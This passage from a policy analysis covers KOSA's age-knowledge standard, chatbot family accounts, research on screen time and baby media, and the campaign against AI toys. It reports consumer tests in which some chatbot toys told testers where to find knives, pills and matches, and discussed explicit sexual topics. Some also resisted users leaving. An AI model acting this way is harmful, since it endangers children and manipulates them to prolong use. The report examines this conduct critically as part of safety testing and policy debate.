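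Fairplay's use of these cases is also awkward given its other positions. NetChoice won *Griffin*, and within months of citing that case as a safeguard, Fairplay asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn another NetChoice victory. *Junior Sports Magazines* protected advertising aimed at young people, which Fairplay exists to oppose.

The two positions are compatible, because a court could protect users' posts and still let the government regulate a company's data practices. But if the FTC tried to use KOSA to suppress a subject, the platform would be the defendant, and one of its best arguments would be that choosing what to recommend is protected speech. Fairplay's brief would make that argument harder to win, because it claims that these companies aren't in the business of speech. The ACLU's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* takes a more careful position from the other side. It calls California's design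 code an impermissible regulation of speech but asks for a narrow ruling that leaves room for other privacy laws.

### How a platform knows a user's age

KOSA's protections apply to users whom a platform knows to be minors, so their reach depends on the knowledge standard, the rule for when a company counts as knowing. The Senate text that Hinkle analyzed covers actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The House package uses "knows or should have known".

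If a user gives her age as 19 but posts about starting ninth grade, the FTC could argue under the Senate wording that the company already had information implying she was a minor. The House wording would make it easier to argue that a careful company would have looked for such clues.

EFF calls the House test "a low, negligence-style standard" and predicts that companies will collect more information about everyone's age before any regulator asks them to. It says age-estimation systems make more mistakes with people of color, people with disabilities, and trans and nonbinary people, and that hackers have already breached age verification companies.

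Jenna Leventoff and Christopher Anders of the ACLU, quoted in Common Dreams, say KOSA would "strongly incentivize" age verification, though it ostensibly does not require it. They worry about adults who lack valid identification and those who would avoid sensitive websites for fear that a data breach might expose their browsing history. CCIA (2026) adds that the House package's "vague and inconsistent knowledge standard" may limit access to speech.

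Hinkle replies that KOSA does not require platforms to check ages or collect extra data to establish them. She says platforms already infer their users' ages to target content at them. Fairplay's California brief made a similar point, citing an internal Meta chart of Instagram's reach among 11- to 13-year-olds. That chart is weak evidence because estimating how many children use a service is much easier than identifying them. The Ninth Circuit has since given Fairplay better support by noting, in both California cases, evidence that companies can estimate ages without asking users for more information.

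Hinkle also accuses some critics of inconsistency. Fight for the Future and the Center for Democracy and Technology had cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a privacy bill proposed in 2022, as their preferred approach. That bill also treated minors differently from adults and contained an almost identical clause saying that it did not require age checks.

This is a good reply to those two groups, and in one respect it is stronger than Hinkle makes it, because ADPPA applied to the largest platforms the same "knew or should have known" test that EFF now criticizes in the House package. But ADPPA required actual knowledge for most smaller companies, which EFF thinks are least able to afford a lawsuit. Hinkle also does not claim that EFF supported ADPPA, so the charge of inconsistency does not apply to EFF, KOSA's most persistent critic on this issue.

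A hypothetical example shows why both sides have a point. A platform has 1,000,000 users, 15% of them minors, and its age estimator identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Users | Flagged as minors | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 150,000 | 135,000 | 15,000 |
| Adults | 850,000 | 42,500 | 807,500 |

The platform misses 15,000 minors. If it asks everyone it has flagged to prove their age, 42,500 adults, almost a quarter of those flagged, must provide a document or a face scan, or accept a teenager's account. Fairplay is right that most adults would never face a check, but tens of thousands would, as EFF says, even though the law does not require any checks.

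The legal risk comes from the 15,000 missed minors, because the FTC might say the company should have known about them. Suppose the company makes its estimator more cautious, so that it catches 98% of minors but flags 15% of adults. It then misses 3,000 minors but asks 127,500 adults for proof of age. A stricter knowledge standard gives companies a reason to make their estimators more cautious.

The company could avoid the problem by giving everyone the same protections, which EFF recommends and California's design code allows. That works for privacy settings, and for autoplay if users can turn it back on. But it works badly for a duty to prevent harm from recommendations, because adults would lose material that the platform hid to protect teenagers.

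### Family accounts for chatbots

The CHATBOT Act relies on parental consent, so Fairplay cannot defend it by saying it leaves age checks to the company. EFF notes that a chatbot provider would need some way to verify that the adult giving consent is the teenager's parent.

EFF objects mainly to the family accounts. As introduced, the bill would require every covered provider to offer parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" of a teenager, with tools to analyze the conversations and alerts if the teenager tries to get around the controls. Parents of teenagers could decline a family account but would still have to consent before the teenager used the chatbot. Parents of children under 13 could consent only through a family account.

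EFF objects that Congress would impose one model of supervision on families that disagree about how much independence a 17-year-old should have. The records would also attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil cases. EFF argues that a teenager who can borrow a library book without a parent's permission should not need permission to ask a chatbot about the same subject.

Golin praised the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act together, saying they would set strong defaults for a chatbot's long-term memory, ban the use of minors' data to train AI models, and prohibit features that cause compulsive use. These are serious reasons to regulate chatbots, but none requires letting parents read a teenager's conversations. Golin's statement did not mention the family accounts, so it did not answer EFF's objection.

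The Center for Democracy and Technology told the committee that the Youth AI Privacy Act would create "important safeguards" for minors' data, but raised concerns about the CHATBOT Act.

### Costs, state laws and the missing duty of care

Trade associations also make practical objections. CCIA says the House package leaves companies facing conflicting state standards, which raises their costs and makes it harder for startups to enter the market. It does not estimate those costs. The Ninth Circuit accepted the complaint about vagueness for parts of the design code but rejected NetChoice's claim that the term "addictive feed" was too vague. The concern for small firms is reasonable, but lawmakers can reduce it by exempting them, as California partly did with its size thresholds.

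House leaders removed the duty of care out of concern for free speech. CCIA, which called the duty "problematic", welcomed the change. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more used to the House's requirement for "reasonable" policies than to a duty of care, which is less tested. NetChoice's Zach Lilly also preferred the House text but said it still treated legal speech as harmful. In the R Street Institute's *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026), Withrow gave House Republicans credit for dropping the duty but argued that the knowledge standard would still push many platforms toward age verification.

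Supporters of the duty think the House's replacement would change very little. In a February letter published by their association, 40 state attorneys general wrote that many companies already have policies on the harms the House listed, and that those policies "have not protected our states' minors from injury" (NAAG, 2026). Their argument is strong because a company can have a reasonable policy on drug sales and still run a recommendation system that leads teenagers to dealers. A duty of care would at least make the company examine that system. But the duty gets this extra power from open-ended wording that the House considered a threat to speech.

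Fairplay still wants the duty too, but it does not share the critics' objection to the House's knowledge standard. Its *KIDS Act Statement* (2026) backed the parents of ParentsSOS, who praised the standard because it "prevents tech companies from pretending they do not know preteens are on their platforms".

Fairplay opposes the industry on preemption. It says federal law should not displace state law "in any way", and it credits the parents with persuading both parties and both chambers to agree. Its position is understandable, because California and other states acted while Congress spent four years arguing over KOSA.

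Fairplay's statements on the House vote do not address what a federal minimum would cost companies if states could add their own rules. The burden would not be great if states only made the same requirements stricter, since a company could follow the strictest law everywhere. Compliance would be more expensive if states adopted different knowledge standards or methods of checking age, because a small company might then need more than one system.

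## Baby videos, screen time and AI toys: is the alarm justified?

The arguments over KOSA are mostly about remedies, but some critics doubt that the problem is as serious as advocates claim. Fairplay's warnings about products combine three claims: that a company has no evidence for the benefits it advertises, that a product behaved badly in tests, and that a product harms children's development. A lack of good studies is enough to support the complaint about advertising, and a few hours of testing can show that a talking bear tells users where to find kitchen knives. Showing harm to development requires research on children that rules out the possibility that those who used the product already differed from those who didn't.

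### Baby Einstein

In May 2006 Fairplay, under its old name, complained to the FTC about two brands of videos for infants, Disney's Baby Einstein and its competitor Brainy Baby. It alleged that the companies deceived parents by advertising the videos as educational without evidence that babies learned anything from them. FTC staff closed the case in December 2007 without taking action, noting that Baby Einstein had removed some testimonials and product descriptions from its website. In 2009 Disney offered refunds on the DVDs. Fairplay treated the offer as an admission that the videos were not educational, while Disney called it an extension of its usual customer guarantee.

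While the complaint was pending, Frederick Zimmerman, Dimitri Christakis and Andrew Meltzoff published evidence for the more serious claim of harm. *Associations between Media Viewing and Language Development in Children Under Age 2 Years* (2007) drew on a telephone survey of 1,008 parents. Among babies aged 8 to 16 months, each daily hour of baby videos was associated with a score about 17 points lower on a standard vocabulary measure, or roughly six to eight fewer words. The researchers found no significant link among toddlers aged 17 to 24 months.

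A survey at a single point in time cannot show that the videos held the babies back. Parents may have played more videos for babies who were already slower to talk, or busy parents may have talked less to their babies and played more videos. The researchers adjusted for family characteristics, but only those they had measured.

Christopher Ferguson and Brent Donnellan then reanalyzed the same data in *Is the Association Between Children's Baby Video Viewing and Poor Language Development Robust?* (2014). They concluded that the association was not robust, because it depended on researchers' statistical choices. That seriously weakens the claim of harm, but a reanalysis of one telephone survey cannot show that the videos were harmless.

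The best evidence on the advertising came from an experiment by Judy DeLoache and colleagues, *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (2010). Babies aged 12 to 18 months who watched a popular DVD several times a week for four weeks learned no more of its words than babies who never saw it. Babies learned most when their parents taught them the words without a video. Fairplay was therefore right to question the educational claims, but nobody has shown that the videos damaged children's language.

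### Screen time

Research on older children has similar problems. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of ways that other researchers might reasonably have chosen. They found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That is a correlation of about 0.06, too weak to predict much about any one teenager. But a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few, and the parents who lobby with Fairplay are talking about individual children.

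The psychologist Candice Odgers made the best-known case against the alarm in a 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. She argued that most studies find no effect, small effects or mixed ones, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. Her criticism is aimed at the wider movement rather than at Fairplay, but Haidt and Fairplay are allies, and his organization has joined Fairplay's campaign against AI toys.

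More recent evidence supports Odgers on the direction of cause but doesn't rule out harm from screens. *Electronic Screen Use and Children's Socioemotional Problems* (2025), by Roberta Vasconcellos and colleagues, combined 117 studies that had followed more than 292,000 children over time. Children who used screens more later had slightly more emotional and behavioral problems, and children with such problems later used screens slightly more. Following children over time helps establish which came first, but something else, such as stress at home, could still cause both.

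Critics also object to measuring screen use in hours. In his book *Unlocked* (2024), the psychologist Pete Etchells argues that "screen time" lumps together activities that have little in common. An hour-long video call with a grandmother counts the same as an hour of diet videos. In a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 American children and found that total screen time at the start did not predict later suicidal behavior. Children whose use was compulsive, or became more so, had roughly two to three times the risk of the others. This study was also observational, so distress may have driven some of the compulsive use.

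These findings fit Fairplay's current legal argument better than its older one. In its 2023 defense of KOSA, the group focused on product features such as autoplay and endless scroll rather than on how many hours teenagers spend online. But it has not dropped the older argument. *Breaking News*, a Fairplay press release (Verghese, 2026), includes the group's standard description of itself, which cites "overwhelming evidence" that marketing to children, "and the excessive screen time it encourages", undermines healthy development. That claim is much stronger than the research on screen time justifies.

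### The AI toy advisory

Fairplay published its warning about AI toys on November 20, 2025, with the support of about 80 organizations and 80 individual experts. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* gives five reasons to avoid them:

- Most run on the same kind of AI as the chatbots that have already harmed children.
- They take advantage of young children's trust by posing as friends.
- They may disrupt children's relationships and resilience, because they offer instant, agreeable responses and smooth over conflict.
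- They collect sensitive data, including voice recordings and, in some toys, video and facial scans.
- They take time from creative play, in which the child makes up the story.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Data collection is the easiest to establish, since a toy cannot hold a conversation without processing a child's voice. On trust, Fairplay cites a finding that 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. That figure comes from a 2017 study of 26 children using smart speakers and other devices, whose title describes it as "initial explorations". The finding suggests that many young children might believe a talking toy, but it isn't evidence that believing one would harm them.

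Fairplay concedes that nobody yet knows how deeply trusting an AI toy affects a young child, but it infers from child development research that the toys "could drastically hurt" social skills. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the advisory labels it as an inference, but its supporters were less careful. Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025) quotes the MIT professor Sherry Turkle as saying, "There is only harm when a child has an AI 'friend'", which nobody had the evidence to claim.

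In the advisory, Fairplay also revives the Baby Einstein complaint, accusing toy companies of claiming that their products boost learning "despite no research". That criticism is fair if the companies have no studies, but Fairplay would also need research to support its own claim that the educational benefits are "minimal". In March 2026 senators made the same argument in a letter urging the FTC to act against deceptive marketing of AI toys, citing the "lack of evidence" for their educational claims (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

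### What the tests found

Most of the evidence that AI toys misbehave comes from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its researchers bought four toys and tested them for inappropriate content, features that prolong use, privacy and parental controls. One, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to be fully tested. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they were leaving.

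| Toy | Dangerous objects | Adult subjects in longer conversations | When the user tried to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12 | Said where to find plastic bags; refused most questions | Kept to clear limits | Sometimes suggested doing something else together |
| Miko 3, a robot for ages 5 to 10 | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little to hold a long conversation | Sometimes objected, or played a music video |
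| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear with no stated age range | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed explicit sexual topics in detail | Said it would be there when the user came back |

Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, performed worst. Once a researcher had raised a sexual topic, it introduced new ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also answered the same question differently when asked again, so the results show some of what the toys can say but not how often they say it. Even without knowing the frequency, a company selling a teddy bear should recognize that this behavior is unacceptable.

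The companies acted quickly. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, reports that OpenAI told NPR it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy suspended sales of its products and announced a safety audit, according to Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*.

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, also tested AI toys and in January 2026 judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, so the rate in ordinary play could differ. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the group advised against the toys for children under 5 and urged "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13. Unlike Turkle, Common Sense Media accepts that better-designed AI toys could in theory help children develop,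 though it says current ones do not meet its conditions.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports improvements in Miko 3, which was less likely than before to protest when researchers ended a conversation and had a chatbot that could be turned off entirely.

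Both sides can cite this pattern. A year after the Kumma scandal, companies were still selling toys with the same basic fault, so bad publicity for one manufacturer had not solved the problem across the market. But the differences between toys suggest that manufacturers can prevent many of these failures, which is a better argument for strict standards than for a permanent ban. None of these tests can show how months with a toy without these faults would affect a four-year-old, because the testers who talked to the toys were adults.

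### The manufacturers' replies

The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, answers that toys sold in the United States must meet more than 100 safety standards and tests, and that its members follow the federal children's privacy law. It says the standards protect "the physical safety of children at play". They were not written to cover what an AI toy might tell a child, such as how to light a match.

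Manufacturers defend their own products in more detail. Curio told NPR that its guardrails were "meticulously designed to protect kids" and that parents could monitor conversations through its app. Miko said that facial recognition was optional, that its robot processed images on the device, and that parents could close a shutter over the camera. In December 2026, Miko told Giella that PIRG's latest report had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails.

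These answers are relevant to concerns about content and privacy, but they depend on the controls working. In its 2026 tests, PIRG found that one toy took photographs even with the setting meant to prevent this turned on. The replies also leave open whether a reliable, private and polite AI companion would be good for a young child.

Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which Fairplay and PIRG asked six manufacturers for details of the AI models they used, their safety testing, their guardrails and their handling of children's data. This was a more modest request than asking them to remove the toys from sale, and companies confident in their testing should be able to meet most of it.

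### The letter to Amazon and eBay

In a letter on November 23, 2026, Fairplay and its allies asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of toys with generative AI chatbots marketed to, or likely to be used by, children under 16. Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, reports that more than 155 groups and experts signed it. They wanted the suspension to last until independent tests showed that the toys were safe, including for children's psychology and development. They also asked for warnings and refunds for existing customers, and for an end to listings that present chatbots to children as friends.

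Some of their complaints did not depend on research into child development. The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many with "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18 in the same listing. One plush bunny for ages 3 and up connected to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

The rest of the letter's argument relied on the precautionary principle, the view that a company should show a product to be safe before selling it. The coalition said sellers should not wait to withdraw toys "one at a time after harm is found". This shifts the burden of proof, so Fairplay has to show only that the risk is plausible and serious enough to justify waiting, not that AI toys damage development.

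The argument is stronger for toys than for social media. A teenager who loses access to an online community may have no substitute, whereas a small child without a talking bear can play with an ordinary one. Waiting mainly hurts manufacturers and any children whom a good AI toy would have helped. There may be such children, since Murray and colleagues cite a study in which an AI chatbot improved results in elementary school English classes for speakers of other languages. However, they note that researchers want specialized tools for this, not the general chatbots in current toys.

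It is hard to decide what would count as proof of safety. Testers can check a toy's answers about knives in a week, and researchers could watch families use one for a few months. But effects on friendships or resilience might take years to appear, and no one can measure them if no child has the toy. The coalition also points out that manufacturers can change a toy's AI remotely, so a toy that passes a test may behave differently after an update. Without a limited test, a temporary suspension could easily become permanent, so a workable rule would need to set one and require companies to repeat it after major changes.

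Some of Fairplay's statements suggest that it would welcome that. The letter would let toys return to sale if they pass independent tests, but Rachel Franz, who directs Fairplay's program for young children, said on December 4 that "there is no place for AI toys in children's lives" as she welcomed eBay's decision to remove them from its marketplaces worldwide. Amazon had already removed many from its US and Canadian sites, and it told PIRG that brands selling AI toys need its approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Verghese quotes Franz as saying that the removals show "that AI toys are unsafe for kids", but the two retailers could have been responding to the evidence, the bad publicity or both.

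### The charge of moral panic

In August 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, published the most direct warning about overreaction to chatbots, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that every new technology prompts lawmakers to "protect the children", and that many are now copying ineffective social media rules. By then, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills. Ambrose writes for policymakers about chatbots in general and does not criticize Fairplay's toy campaign.

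Ambrose does not deny that chatbots can hurt children. The report says that recent child suicides, shootings and cases of radicalization show a "clear need" for effective rules. It recommends better parental controls, more research, industry standards and specific safeguards for conversations about suicide. It opposes banning chatbots for all minors, relying on warning labels, spreading the "addiction" narrative and scapegoating sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users.

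That last point conflicts with Fairplay's advisory, which treats constant agreeableness as one of the main dangers of AI toys. Neither side has the evidence to settle the disagreement. Past panics over other media are a good reason to demand proof of harm, but they aren't evidence of how AI toys affect toddlers. Fairplay has the same problem when it cites chatbots' harm to teenagers as evidence about toys for much younger children.

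ITIF's preference for "targeted safeguards that address documented harms" works well for the failures PIRG found, because anyone can test whether a toy still tells children where to find knives. It is less useful when a possible harm develops slowly and nobody has studied it yet. Calling the whole campaign a moral panic would be wrong, since part of it rests on repeated tests that led companies to act. The label fits better when supporters present a hypothesis about child development as an established fact.

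### California's ban and the proposed federal study

As a precaution, California has banned making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, starting January 1, 2027. The ban expires on January 1, 2031, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867*. New York has passed a five-year moratorium on such toys for children aged 12 and under, which takes effect on February 22, 2027. A U.S. House bill would ban chatbot toys nationwide, according to the Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026).

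The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* criticized an earlier version of the bill, which covered products for anyone under 18. It warned that the bill's definition could include tutoring tools and other educational products designed around play. Lawmakers lowered the age to 16, which narrows the problem but does not remove it, since younger children use educational products too. The foundation also objected that a temporary ban only postpones deciding how to regulate the toys.

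Whether that objection proves right depends on what researchers learn before 2031. The Senate's toy safety bill, which a committee approved in August, would have the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine study AI toys. The Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) says the study would examine risks to children's physical, mental, emotional and social well-being. The bill would also require the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to give Congress a plan for dealing with the toys, because current law leaves a gap in authority over mental and emotional harm.

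The *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026) would require the National Academies to begin the study within six months of the bill becoming law. The study would be most useful if it included new research that followed children using different toys and compared them with similar children who had none. A review of existing work would have much less evidence to draw on. If Congress does not pass the bill and no one else pays for such research, California's ban could end before researchers know much more about how the toys affect development.
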